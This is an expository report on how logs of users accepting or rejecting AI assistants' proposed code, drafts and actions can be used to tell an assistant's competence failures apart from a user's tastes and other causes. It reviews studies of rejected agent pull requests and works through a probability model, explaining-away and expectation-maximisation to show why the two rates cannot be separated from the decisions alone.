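# Learning from a user's accept or reject decisions: telling an assistant's mistakes from a user's tastes

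## What one accept or reject decision can mean

Many AI assistants show users their work before it takes effect. A coding assistant shows a change to a program, an email assistant shows a draft reply, and an agent (an assistant that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line) asks for permission to run a command. The user says yes or no, and the software logs the answer. These logs grow quickly and require no extra effort from the user, so companies that build assistants want to use them to learn how well the assistant works and what each user likes, and some already do. But a single yes or no doesn't separate the two, and it can also reflect reasons unrelated to either.

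Suppose a developer who maintains a shop's website asks a coding assistant to change the function that loads a customer's orders so that it retries when the network fails. The assistant proposes about twenty lines of code, and she clicks "reject".

The log records her rejection the same way whatever her reason. She may have seen a bug that makes the new code keep trying forever if the server stays down, so the page never loads. Or the code may work, but she dislikes how it reads because it counts attempts in a loop where she would have used a small retry library. Or a colleague may have fixed the same fault an hour earlier, so she no longer needs the change.

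### The possible causes

From here on, a *decision* is a user's accept or reject of one proposed output or action. The endless retry is a *competence failure*, meaning that the output fails a standard that the request sets or that any informed user would apply. A false statement in a summary and a hotel booking for the wrong date are also competence failures. The unwanted loop is a *taste mismatch*, meaning that the output does what the user asked, and another informed user might accept it, but this user wants it done differently. The colleague's fix is a *third cause*, meaning a reason for the decision other than competence or taste. There are several kinds of third cause, and most of them can also lead a user to accept an output.

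| Cause | Behind a rejection | Behind an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The code retries forever | The code works |
| Taste | She dislikes the loop | It reads as she would have written it |
| Third cause: need | A colleague has already fixed the fault | She needs some fix today and this one will do |
| Third cause: attention | She was typing and never looked at it | She approved it unread |
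| Third cause: cost of repair | – | Mending it is quicker than starting afresh |
| Third cause: trial | – | She wants to run it before she judges it |
| Third cause: slip | She hit the wrong key | She hit the wrong key |

Several rows can be true at once. She may reject the change for its loop without noticing that it also contains the endless retry. A test that finds this bug therefore does not prove that the bug caused her decision.

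Ordinary project records contain many examples of the "need" row. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read the discussions around rejected pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. One maintainer closed an agent's fix with the words "Closed in favor of #1356", referring to another pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) also lists changes that other developers had already made, and pull requests that people opened to verify something and never meant to merge.

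A recorded rejection doesn't always mean that the user judged the output. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) describe how GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, at the time recorded a rejection when the programmer pressed Escape or kept typing something different. They had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they were doing at each moment. The programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall, but only 12% of those shown while they were thinking about what to write next. Suggestion quality may explain part of the gap, since programmers stop to check a promising suggestion but continue with their own thoughts when it is useless. The sample is also small and the tool is old. Still, under that logging rule, a rejection may mean only that the programmer was busy. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using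 Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) similarly treats fast typing with few pauses as a sign that the programmer is concentrating and less open to suggestions.

Even when a user deliberately refuses a request, it can be unclear what they are refusing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. The shop developer's click is similarly ambiguous, because she may object to these twenty lines or to any change in that function.

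### Coding conventions, the hard case

Suppose the shop's team always sends network calls through its own helper function, and the assistant's change calls the network directly. The code works, but every member of the team would reject it. Is that a competence failure or a taste mismatch?

In this report, a convention counts as the group's taste until the request or the project's documents state it, and as a requirement afterwards. If the contributor guide or her request specifies the helper, the direct call is a competence failure. If neither does, the direct call is a taste mismatch, even though the whole team shares the taste, because an informed developer from elsewhere could accept the code.

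This line is somewhat arbitrary. Anyone who reads the files can see a convention that every file follows, and one could argue that an informed user would apply it. Counting only written rules lets an outsider check each one against the guide, but it classes as taste some real requirements that everybody on the team knows and nobody recorded. *"Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk"* (2026) gives an idea of who holds that knowledge. It examined developers' replies to review comments that AI agents had left on their code. Core developers wrote 81 of the 112 replies that rejected a comment because it went against an intentional design decision. A newcomer to the project or an assistant would often not know of such a decision.

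*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line in sorting developers' replies to CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on proposed code. CodeRabbit advised one developer to add error handling, and the developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." The paper classes the suggestion as valid but out of step with the developer's practice. The rule above gives the same answer, unless someone had already stated that the project was a prototype. The paper classes comments outside a pull request's purpose as invalid, which also fits the rule if the pull request's description had set the scope. These cases concern advice about a person's code, whereas the shop developer is judging code the assistant wrote, but the question of what someone had stated beforehand is the same.

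Abujadallah and colleagues advise projects to list unacceptable approaches in the instruction file that an agent reads before it starts. Once the shop's team adds a sentence about its helper to that file, the direct call changes from a taste mismatch to a competence failure, even though the code is the same. Anyone who labels old decisions therefore needs the project's documents as they stood on the date of each decision.

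### What an acceptance can hide

An acceptance is no easier to interpret than a rejection. The obvious explanation is that the work is good and suits the user, but she may also have accepted it without reading it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. These are self-reports from volunteers about actions such as running a command or reading a file, so they do not measure how often code goes unread. They do show that care in one kind of decision is a poor predictor of care in another. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a fifth of respondents approved requests by default, and interviewees described clicking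 through familiar prompts or approving in a rush to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence of what the user wants. A developer can also look closely at a suggestion, miss a bug in it and accept, as *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) points out.

Other people accept work they know is flawed, and by accepting it they mean something like "close enough to fix". In *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), a study of software that translates code between programming languages, participants would rather correct an imperfect translation than rewrite the code by hand, at least up to some number of errors. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) accepted function names that looked about right and then checked whether the functions existed.

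Users may also accept a suggestion before judging it. *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that checking whether a Copilot suggestion works usually means applying it, running the tests and undoing it if necessary. Mozannar and colleagues found that some programmers accepted code only to see it with syntax colouring, or to see where the next suggestions would lead. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted but put off checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommend counting the suggestions that remain in the code after, say, ten minutes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports "accepted and retained characters" separately from the acceptance rate. Measuring retention excludes many suggestions that users accepted to try out or repair, but not those they accepted unread, because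 bugs that nobody has noticed also stay in the code.

### Two things to learn, and two kinds of repair

A company that collects such decisions may want to estimate two things from them. The *competence model*, *c*, estimates how likely the system is to do a given kind of task correctly. The *preference model*, *t*, estimates how likely this user is to want a given kind of output, assuming it is correct. Because *t* assumes correctness, a developer who likes automatic retries but has rejected five broken ones should still have a high *t* for retries.

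Users care about both accuracy and how well an assistant fits their tastes. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025) sorted user reviews of coding assistants by what people liked. Accuracy came first, with 39 positive mentions, and the ability to customise the assistant came seventh, with 12. One reviewer valued customisation because it made the tool match developers' own coding style.

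The two problems also need different fixes. Endless retries are wrong for everyone, so the system needs further training, tests that the assistant must run before it proposes anything, or closer human review of that kind of task. The disliked loop can be fixed with a line in one user's settings, and a change for all users would annoy those who prefer loops. If the assistant broke the retry and then wrongly concluded that she dislikes retries, that would be a *wrong-cause update*, a change to the preference model made because of a competence failure. The term also covers the reverse mistake, marking down the system's skill because one user dislikes loops.

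For some purposes, the cause of a rejection hardly matters. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits and project preferences, along with properties of the code and the working environment, distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones. It used them in a filter that predicts acceptance before a suggestion appears. Such a filter can hold back a suggestion a user would reject without anyone knowing why, which may be good enough for deciding what to show but doesn't help in deciding what to fix.

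*Credit assignment* means working out which cause, choice or step deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. For a single decision, the result is a *cause probability*, which is the probability that a particular cause produced the decision, given the decision and the other evidence. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Accept or reject clicks alone may not make a cause probability identifiable, however many there are. A *correctness check*, such as a test suite or an expert's review, adds evidence from outside the user's decision about whether the output was correct.

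### Single decisions, comparisons and offline work

Much of the training of language models uses a different kind of answer, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, use the standard formula for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the scores that a user privately gives to outputs A and B, then

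P(user prefers B to A) = σ(R(B) − R(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as B's score rises further above the other. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an additive constant, and they don't show whether either output was good enough to use.

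A yes or no does bear on that question, because it compares the output with whatever the user would do instead, such as write the code herself, ask again or leave things as they are. But the value of that alternative depends on her circumstances. She loses nothing by rejecting the output if a colleague has already fixed the problem, and a lot if she has a deadline. When she chooses between two outputs, such circumstances affect both about equally and largely cancel. Differences in competence and taste remain, and the choice doesn't show which of them decided it. She may pick B because A has a bug or because she dislikes the loop in A. In some pairs, neither output is better. *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* (2014) describes two fixes for one fault, where some engineers prefer the fix with the smaller impact and others prefer the one that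 leaves fewer irregularities in the code. The essay says that anyone who asks which fix is better should allow "None" as an answer.

The problem is older than AI assistants. Recommender systems have long learned from what people click, watch or buy, which researchers call implicit feedback, instead of asking for ratings. This feedback has the same weakness, since a customer may buy a book as a gift and not for their own taste. Learning from accept or reject decisions also draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions earn a reward. When researchers could not write a formula for the reward, they used a person's approval instead. Tucker and colleagues name two more recent forerunners: dueling bandits, where a program learns from choices between pairs of options, and coactive learning, where it learns from a user's improvements to what it offered.

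The methods that matter here work *offline*, meaning they use logged data without asking the user new questions or running new trials. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a post from the code editor company Cursor, describes the opposite arrangement. Cursor trains its suggestion model on users' accepts and rejects, and each training step needs decisions about suggestions from the current version of the model. The company therefore releases a new version and gathers fresh data every one and a half to two hours. Offline methods can't do this, nor can they use the simplest remedy, which is to ask the user why she rejected a suggestion. They can still run an old proposal through a test suite, since the user sees nothing new. In the shop developer's case, they can use her request, the twenty lines, the word "reject", and whatever else the project recorded that day, such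 as a colleague's fix an hour before.

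## Why people reject an AI system's work

People sometimes explain why they rejected an AI system's work, although a log of their decisions doesn't include the reason. Researchers have paid reviewers to name a reason, read the discussions around rejected work, and asked users why they stepped in while an agent was working. Most of this evidence comes from programming.

### What maintainers object to

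In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The pull requests tried to resolve 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. Five models wrote the code, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a given change. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and in the second case they chose a main reason:

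- core functionality, if the change did not fix the issue or had bugs
- breaking other code
- code quality, if the code was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's standards

In the main analysis, every AI-written patch (set of code changes) that the maintainers saw had already passed the tests. METR estimates that the maintainers would still reject roughly half, even after allowing for inconsistency in their verdicts. All three reasons for rejection came up, in proportions that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than the model before it, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. GPT-5 did markedly worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many rejections were for functional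 errors rather than style, so passing the tests is weak evidence of correctness.

The first two of METR's categories are competence failures. "Code quality" can be a failure of competence or a matter of taste, depending on whether someone had stated the standard beforehand.

### Rejecting code that had already passed review

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them and rejected the other 15 or so, even though those had passed review before.

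The code was the same in both reviews, so the difference must come from the reviewer or the circumstances. The second reviewer may have had different tastes from the first. The issues were old, so the project's standards may have changed. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and some verdicts may have been careless. On average, they judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which METR takes as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective.

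The 68% figure does not measure how much of the disagreement is taste. Each patch went to one maintainer, so a lasting difference between two maintainers looks the same as one maintainer's inconsistency. Showing the same maintainer the same patch a few months later would help separate the two. The sample is also only 47 patches, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 81%.

To correct for this noise, METR divides its results by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The correction makes sense if maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. Suppose both are true, and that 50 out of 100 test-passing patches are as good as the merged human ones. The maintainers would accept 34 of the good patches and reject the other 16, along with all 50 bad ones. About a quarter of the rejections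 (16 of 66) would then be of good work, so a program that took every rejection as proof of a fault would be wrong that often, even with expert reviewers who were paid to be careful.

Asking reviewers for one main reason also hides the others. In an earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), METR staff checked 15 pull requests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for five kinds of fault. None was ready to merge, and every one had at least three of the five faults, so a reviewer who had to pick one reason for rejecting it would have left out at least two others. Of the four that passed the tests, one still got the core functionality wrong, three had formatting problems, and all four had too few tests of their own.

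### Rejected pull requests in public projects

Outside a paid study, reviewers don't have to give a reason for a rejection. Four studies from 2026 examined rejected pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of more than 930,000 coding-agent pull requests from the first seven months of 2025.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, studied 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. Two people read the discussion of each one and found no stated reason for the rejection in 67.9% of cases. The rate was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for humans, so maintainers often give no reason whether an agent or a human wrote the code.

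Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still online. The largest group, 228, were closed without meaningful human involvement. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests.

Abujadallah and colleagues studied 306 rejected bug fixes and found no clear reason for 151 of them. The most common reason they did find was inactivity, which accounted for 53 cases. Those pull requests closed automatically after nobody had touched them for a set time.

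Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, excluded pull requests without human comments and then inspected 353 rejections. They attributed 126 to a failure by the agent and 110 to the project's workflow, and classified the other 117 as unknown.

None of these studies sorts its cases by competence, taste and third causes. The grouping in the table below is this report's own, based on the studies' published categories, and some of the choices are debatable. Competence covers wrong or incomplete code, failed builds and tests, ignored instructions, licence problems, changes sent to the wrong place, and agents that crashed or ran out of quota before they produced a fix. Taste covers designs that maintainers thought poor, approaches they decided against, changes too large or complicated for them, and features they did not want. Third causes include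 duplicates, outdated or postponed changes, and pull requests opened only as an experiment. "Unclassifiable" means that nobody gave a usable reason or that the pull request lapsed. A lapse may mean that the maintainers were busy or thought the code wasn't worth an answer.

| Study | Rejections by agents | Competence | Taste | Third cause | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 3% | 4% | 14% | 78% |
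| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 28% | 4% | 28% | 41% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 23% | 3% | 8% | 67% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | no category | 31% | 33% |

The last row uses Peralta and colleagues' own split, which counts inactivity as a workflow cause. Counting lapses the same way would lower the unclassifiable share to 70% for Nakashima and colleagues and 49% for Abujadallah and colleagues. Ehsani and colleagues do not separate lapses from silent closures.

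The competence column ranges from 3% to 36%, although all four samples come from the same collection. Much of the gap comes from what each team accepted as evidence. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion and left test failures to future work. Ehsani and colleagues also counted 99 cases of failed builds and tests, without which their competence share would drop from 28% to 10%. But maintainers may have closed some of those cases for another reason, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

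The mix of agents also affects the reasons for rejection. Devin, one of the five, can close its own pull requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32% of its rejections in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. This reflects a product setting and is weak evidence about the code. Abujadallah and colleagues' sample includes 26 cases where the agent crashed, became unreachable or hit a usage limit. Counting those as third causes rather than competence failures lowers the sample's competence share from 23% to 15%.

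The unclassifiable cases may not have the same mix of causes as the rest. Among the cases with a known cause, competence accounts for 15% in the first study in the table, 46% in the second, 70% in the third and 53% in the fourth, so there is no stable proportion to apply to the others. Maintainers may also be more willing to explain some reasons than others. Writing "duplicate of another pull request" takes one line, while telling a contributor that the code is ugly takes more effort. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that found mostly functional failures among rejected pull requests with review comments, but that result may reflect what reviewers bother to write down as much as why they reject. If the unexplained cases could have any cause, the competence share in Nakashima and colleagues' sample could be anywhere between 3% and 81%.

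Even people who read the whole discussion can disagree about the reason. Two of the researchers on the bug-fix study labelled each case separately, and a third had to settle 93 of the 306. Peralta and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often, but they were choosing between three broad categories rather than fifteen. *VeeReview* (2026) notes another limit of the bug-fix study: it reconstructs reasons after the decision. People may not have stated their deciding reasons in the thread.

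### Is taste really so rare?

Taste accounts for only 3% or 4% of rejections in the three studies that allow for it as a reason. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a similar share, with 3.7% of the rejections it examined due to style or formatting. These figures are probably too low. Abujadallah and colleagues chose bug fixes partly because they expected technical problems, rather than preferences, to explain most rejections of such work. In all of these samples, a rejection counts as unexplained if the maintainer disliked the code but closed the pull request without comment.

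Rejections labeled as duplicates can also reflect taste. Nakashima and colleagues' largest named category for agents, at 9%, covers cases where the project or the contributor chose a different solution first. Sometimes the other fix arrived earlier, and sometimes the maintainers compared the two and preferred the other. Conversely, the table counts Ehsani and colleagues' "unwanted feature" category as taste, but their example is a comment that newer changes had already replaced the work, which is a third cause, separate from mistakes and taste.

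METR's maintainers had to give a reason for every rejection, and code quality was a major one. This suggests that many of the unexplained rejections in the public record were matters of taste, although some of METR's code-quality rejections were for breaking stated standards.

### Why users interrupt a web agent

Someone who watches an agent work can step in before it finishes, and may do so for different reasons than someone who rejects a finished pull request. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent that operated the browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and each participant chose the other ten. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. The researchers studied the notes and answers participants gave after each task and found three broad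 reasons for stepping in.

Guo and colleagues give three reasons why users took control from an agent. The first was to correct errors, such as when the agent clicked the wrong element or got stuck in a loop. The second was that the agent's actions did not match the user's preferences. The third was to help with something the agent handled badly, such as a captcha or a complicated menu, and this group includes users who took control before anything had gone wrong. They do not report how often each reason occurred.

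Their "preference" group includes both competence failures and taste mismatches, as this report uses those terms. In one case, an agent ignored a user's limit of $100 for a pair of shoes, which is a competence failure because the user had stated the limit. In other cases, users asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised that they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was about to buy. That is a taste mismatch, and nobody could have found the preference in the request, because the users had not yet thought of it.

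Some participants stopped the agent because earlier attempts had gone wrong, especially if a mistake would be impossible to undo. These interruptions reflected what the users had come to expect of the agent, so they are weak evidence that the step on the screen was wrong.

### When doubts about skill change a preference

Expectations can also change what people say they want. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this in comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on such judgements.) They keep the shape of the Bradley–Terry formula but change what goes into the scores:

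P(person prefers B to A) = σ(α(S(B) − S(A)))

Here *S* measures how good the actions in each piece of behaviour look to someone who expects the agent to continue in a particular way, and α sets how closely people's choices follow these scores. Two people who want the same outcome can therefore disagree because they have different expectations about what the agent will do next.

In one of the paper's examples, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action leads to a second choice, where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. If the agent chooses well with probability *p*, the risky action is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. Someone who believes *p* is 0.8 values it at +6 and prefers the risky action, while someone who believes *p* is 0.3 values it at −4 and prefers the safe one. An observer who saw only their choices could easily conclude that the second person was more cautious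 by nature.

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on people with a driving simulator. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other left more room for error. The researchers recruited 259 people, removed those who failed attention checks, and analysed 46 per group.

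People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and a randomly chosen person from the crash group would give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the result may not hold for more hesitant judgements.

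For accept or reject decisions, this means that the user herself may mix up *c* and *t* when she decides. A developer who has seen the assistant write code that retries forever may reject its next ambitious change and accept a timid one, even if both work and she would have liked the ambitious one from a colleague. This is an extrapolation from an experiment that used driving clips, not an assistant's code. Stated distrust of AI is rare among rejected pull requests, at 0.2% in Nakashima and colleagues' agent sample and 1.8% in the security study, but people can act on a doubt without writing it down.

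### From maintainers to people with their own assistant

The percentages in the table come from public projects, so they should not serve as starting estimates for a private assistant. Maintainers of public projects judge work on behalf of a group, may never have asked for it, and must look after the code for years. Many contributors may be working on the same problem, which helps explain the duplicates. The shop developer asked for her change a minute ago and is the only person who has to like it. When she rejects it for a third cause, that cause is more likely to be a slip or an unread suggestion than a rival pull request.

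*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, with data up to September 2026. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in a further 4.5% of turns. Across all agents, users committed 59.4% of the agent-produced code to their projects.

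These figures measure how much users object to, but not why. A failure report is probably about the agent's competence, whereas a correction can concern a bug or a preference. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, so the sample consists of early adopters working in public repositories. A language model labeled the pushback. Users kept more of the agent's output, 65.0%, in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or users may have checked it less carefully.

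Most of the systems in the studies of why users reject AI work are now out of date. If newer models make fewer functional errors, taste and other causes will account for a larger share of rejections, even if they are no more common than before. Suppose that 40 of 100 rejections come from functional errors and 60 from other causes. Halving the errors leaves 80 rejections, and the other causes then account for 75% of them instead of 60%.

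Differences between users still seem to matter with current models. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 58 recorded coding sessions with five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, using a simulated version of each original user to reply. The top-ranked model depended on how the user worked, such as whether they gave the details at the start or raised requests as they came up. In a separate test, 16 developers read replays of their own sessions with three agents, and 10 changed their minds about which agent was best. A simulator wrote the users' replies in both tests, and it sometimes asked for work that the real user had never requested.

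## Why the decision alone cannot reveal its cause

People often reject an AI system's work without giving a reason. A simple model shows why a company can't separate the rate of mistakes from the rate of dislikes using these decisions alone, however many it collects.

### A model with two conditions

Suppose a user accepts an output only if it is correct and she wants it. Leave out third causes for now, and suppose that she notices every fault. The output is correct with probability *c*. She wants it with probability *t*, which as before assumes correctness, so even a faulty output can count as one she would want. Suppose also that the two are independent, meaning that an output's correctness has no bearing on whether she likes its style. Then

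P(accept) = *c* × *t*

With *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, she accepts 60% of what she sees. On average, 100 proposals divide like this:

| | She would want it | She would not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 (accepted) | 20 (rejected) |
| Faulty | 15 (rejected) | 5 (rejected) |

The log contains only the totals, 60 acceptances and 40 rejections.

An acceptance rate of 0.60 in the log fits any value of *c* from 0.60 to 1, as long as *t* = 0.60/*c*. Neither number can be below 0.60, because the other would then have to be above 1. The rate fits *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, but it fits *c* = 0.6 and *t* = 1 equally well, in which case every rejected output was faulty. It also fits *c* = 1 and *t* = 0.6, in which case the assistant never makes a mistake and she rejects outputs only because of her tastes.

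More data doesn't narrow this range. The probability of a particular log with *k* acceptances and *n* − *k* rejections is

(*ct*)^*k* × (1 − *ct*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here *c* and *t* appear only as a product, so the product is identifiable but the individual values are not. Multiplying *c* by some number and dividing *t* by the same number leaves the probability of every possible log unchanged, provided that neither value goes above 1. No analysis of the decisions can therefore distinguish two pairs with the same product. A million decisions would fix the product to within about a tenth of a percentage point and still leave *c* anywhere between 0.60 and 1.

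### What a rejection suggests if the rates are known

Suppose the company has learned from another source that *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75. It can then read the probability of each cause off the table. Of the 40 rejected outputs, 20 were faulty, so the probability of a fault is 0.50. She would not have wanted 25 of them, a probability of 0.625, and 5 were both faulty and unwanted, a probability of 0.125. The first two probabilities add up to more than 1 because both include those 5 outputs.

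In general,

P(faulty | rejected) = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *ct*)

With an acceptance rate of 0.60, the probability that a rejected output is faulty is (1 − *c*)/0.4. It equals 0 if *c* is 1, and it equals 1 if *c* is 0.60. So the acceptance rate alone puts no limit on this probability.

Correctness and taste are independent before the decision, but knowing the decision makes them dependent. Suppose the shop developer rejects a change, and the company later learns that she dislikes the loop in it. Of the 25 rejected outputs that she would not have wanted, 5 were faulty, so the probability of a fault drops from 0.50 to 0.20. If a test instead finds a bug in the rejected change, the probability that she disliked it drops from 0.625 to 0.25, because she would not have wanted 5 of the 20 faulty outputs. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Either cause can account for the rejection on its own,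 so evidence for one leaves less reason to suspect the other. The probability of the other cause returns to what it was before she decided, not to zero.

Evidence against a cause works the other way. If the rejected code was definitely correct, then in this model she must have disliked it.

### How much a rejection should count against taste

Suppose the company wants to estimate *t*, and someone has checked all 100 outputs for faults. The developer would have rejected the 20 faulty ones whether or not she liked their style, so those rejections contain no information about her taste. She accepted 60 of the other 80, so *t* = 60/80 = 0.75.

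Usually nobody knows which of the rejected outputs were correct. Each rejection should then count against *t* only in proportion to the probability that the output was correct:

*w* = P(correct | rejected) = *c*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *ct*)

In the example, *w* is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so the 40 rejections count as 20 and the estimate is 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75, as before. Counting every rejection in full would give 0.60, a wrong-cause update.

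This weight follows from the likelihood. A rejection contributes −1/(1 − *t*) to the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to *t* if the output is known to be correct, and −*c*/(1 − *ct*) if the output is unchecked. Dividing the second expression by the first gives *w*.

Using *c* itself as the weight would be a mistake. An output is correct with probability 0.8 before she decides, but her rejection is evidence of a fault and lowers that probability to 0.5. A weight of 0.8 would give an estimate for *t* of about 0.65.

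The weight also depends on how often the assistant gets that kind of task right. If *t* is 0.75, a rejection counts for 0.92 when the assistant is right 98% of the time, but only 0.20 when it is right half the time. When a test shows that the shop developer's retry code never stops, the weight drops to zero.

Researchers in search advertising used the same way of counting long before coding assistants existed. In 2007, Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, in *Predicting Clicks*, modelled a click on an advertisement as the product of two probabilities:

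P(click) = P(seen) × P(click | seen)

Users often miss advertisements low on the page, so a missing click may not reflect the advertisement's appeal. Richardson and colleagues therefore estimated how many times people saw an advertisement without clicking, added its clicks to get its total views, and measured its appeal as clicks divided by views. Here, the advertisement being seen corresponds to the assistant's work being correct, and its appeal corresponds to the user wanting that work.

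### Estimating both rates at once

The weight depends on *c* and *t*, which are the numbers the company is trying to find. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method for such circular problems. It alternates between filling in the hidden facts and re-estimating the rates:

1. Guess *c* and *t*.
2. Expectation step: use the guesses to compute *w*, the probability that a rejected output was correct.
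3. Maximisation step: treat *w* as a fractional count. The new *c* is (acceptances + *w* × rejections) / all decisions. The new *t* is acceptances / (acceptances + *w* × rejections).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Take the log with 60 acceptances and 40 rejections, and start with 0.9 for both rates. Then *w* is 0.09/0.19, or 0.474, so about 19 of the 40 rejected outputs count as correct. The new *c* is 0.79 and the new *t* is 0.76. A second round gives the same numbers, so the method has finished. Other starting guesses give other answers:

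| Starting guess | Final estimate | P(faulty given rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.90, *t* = 0.90 | *c* = 0.79, *t* = 0.76 | 0.53 |
| *c* = 0.95, *t* = 0.70 | *c* = 0.94, *t* = 0.64 | 0.15 |
| *c* = 0.70, *t* = 0.95 | *c* = 0.64, *t* = 0.93 | 0.90 |

All three answers fit the log equally well. In step 3, the product of the new *c* and the new *t* equals acceptances divided by all decisions, whatever *w* is. One round therefore matches the acceptance rate, and the starting guess alone determines the split between *c* and *t*. This is easy to overlook because the program stops normally and prints two precise-looking numbers. Starting from a prior belief about *c* and *t* has a similar limitation, because the data sharpen the estimate of their product and the prior determines the rest.

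Yet EM works on some search logs. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, 2018) applies it to searches of people's own emails and stored files. The model again multiplies two probabilities, that the user examines a position in the list and that the document there is relevant. Unlike the 60/40 log, these logs record where each document appeared.

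### How position helps in search

In these models, moving a document up the list makes people more likely to see it but doesn't make it more relevant. If the same document gets 30 clicks per 100 searches at the top and 10 in third place, users must be three times as likely to look at the top position as at the third. Richardson and colleagues suggested measuring this difference by showing one advertisement at several positions. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine to test four explanations of how position affects clicks.

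Such experiments make the search service worse while they run. Wang and colleagues measured the harm with mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the results people click are nearer the top. Shuffling the top three email results lowered it by 14%, and shuffling the top five files lowered it by 31%, so they tried EM on ordinary clicks instead. The usual form of EM needs the same document to appear many times at several positions, which a private email rarely does. They therefore predicted relevance from a document's features instead of estimating it separately for each document. An assistant's log has the same problem, because the shop developer sees her twenty lines only once. Any estimate would have to group proposals by features such as the kind of task and the style of the code.

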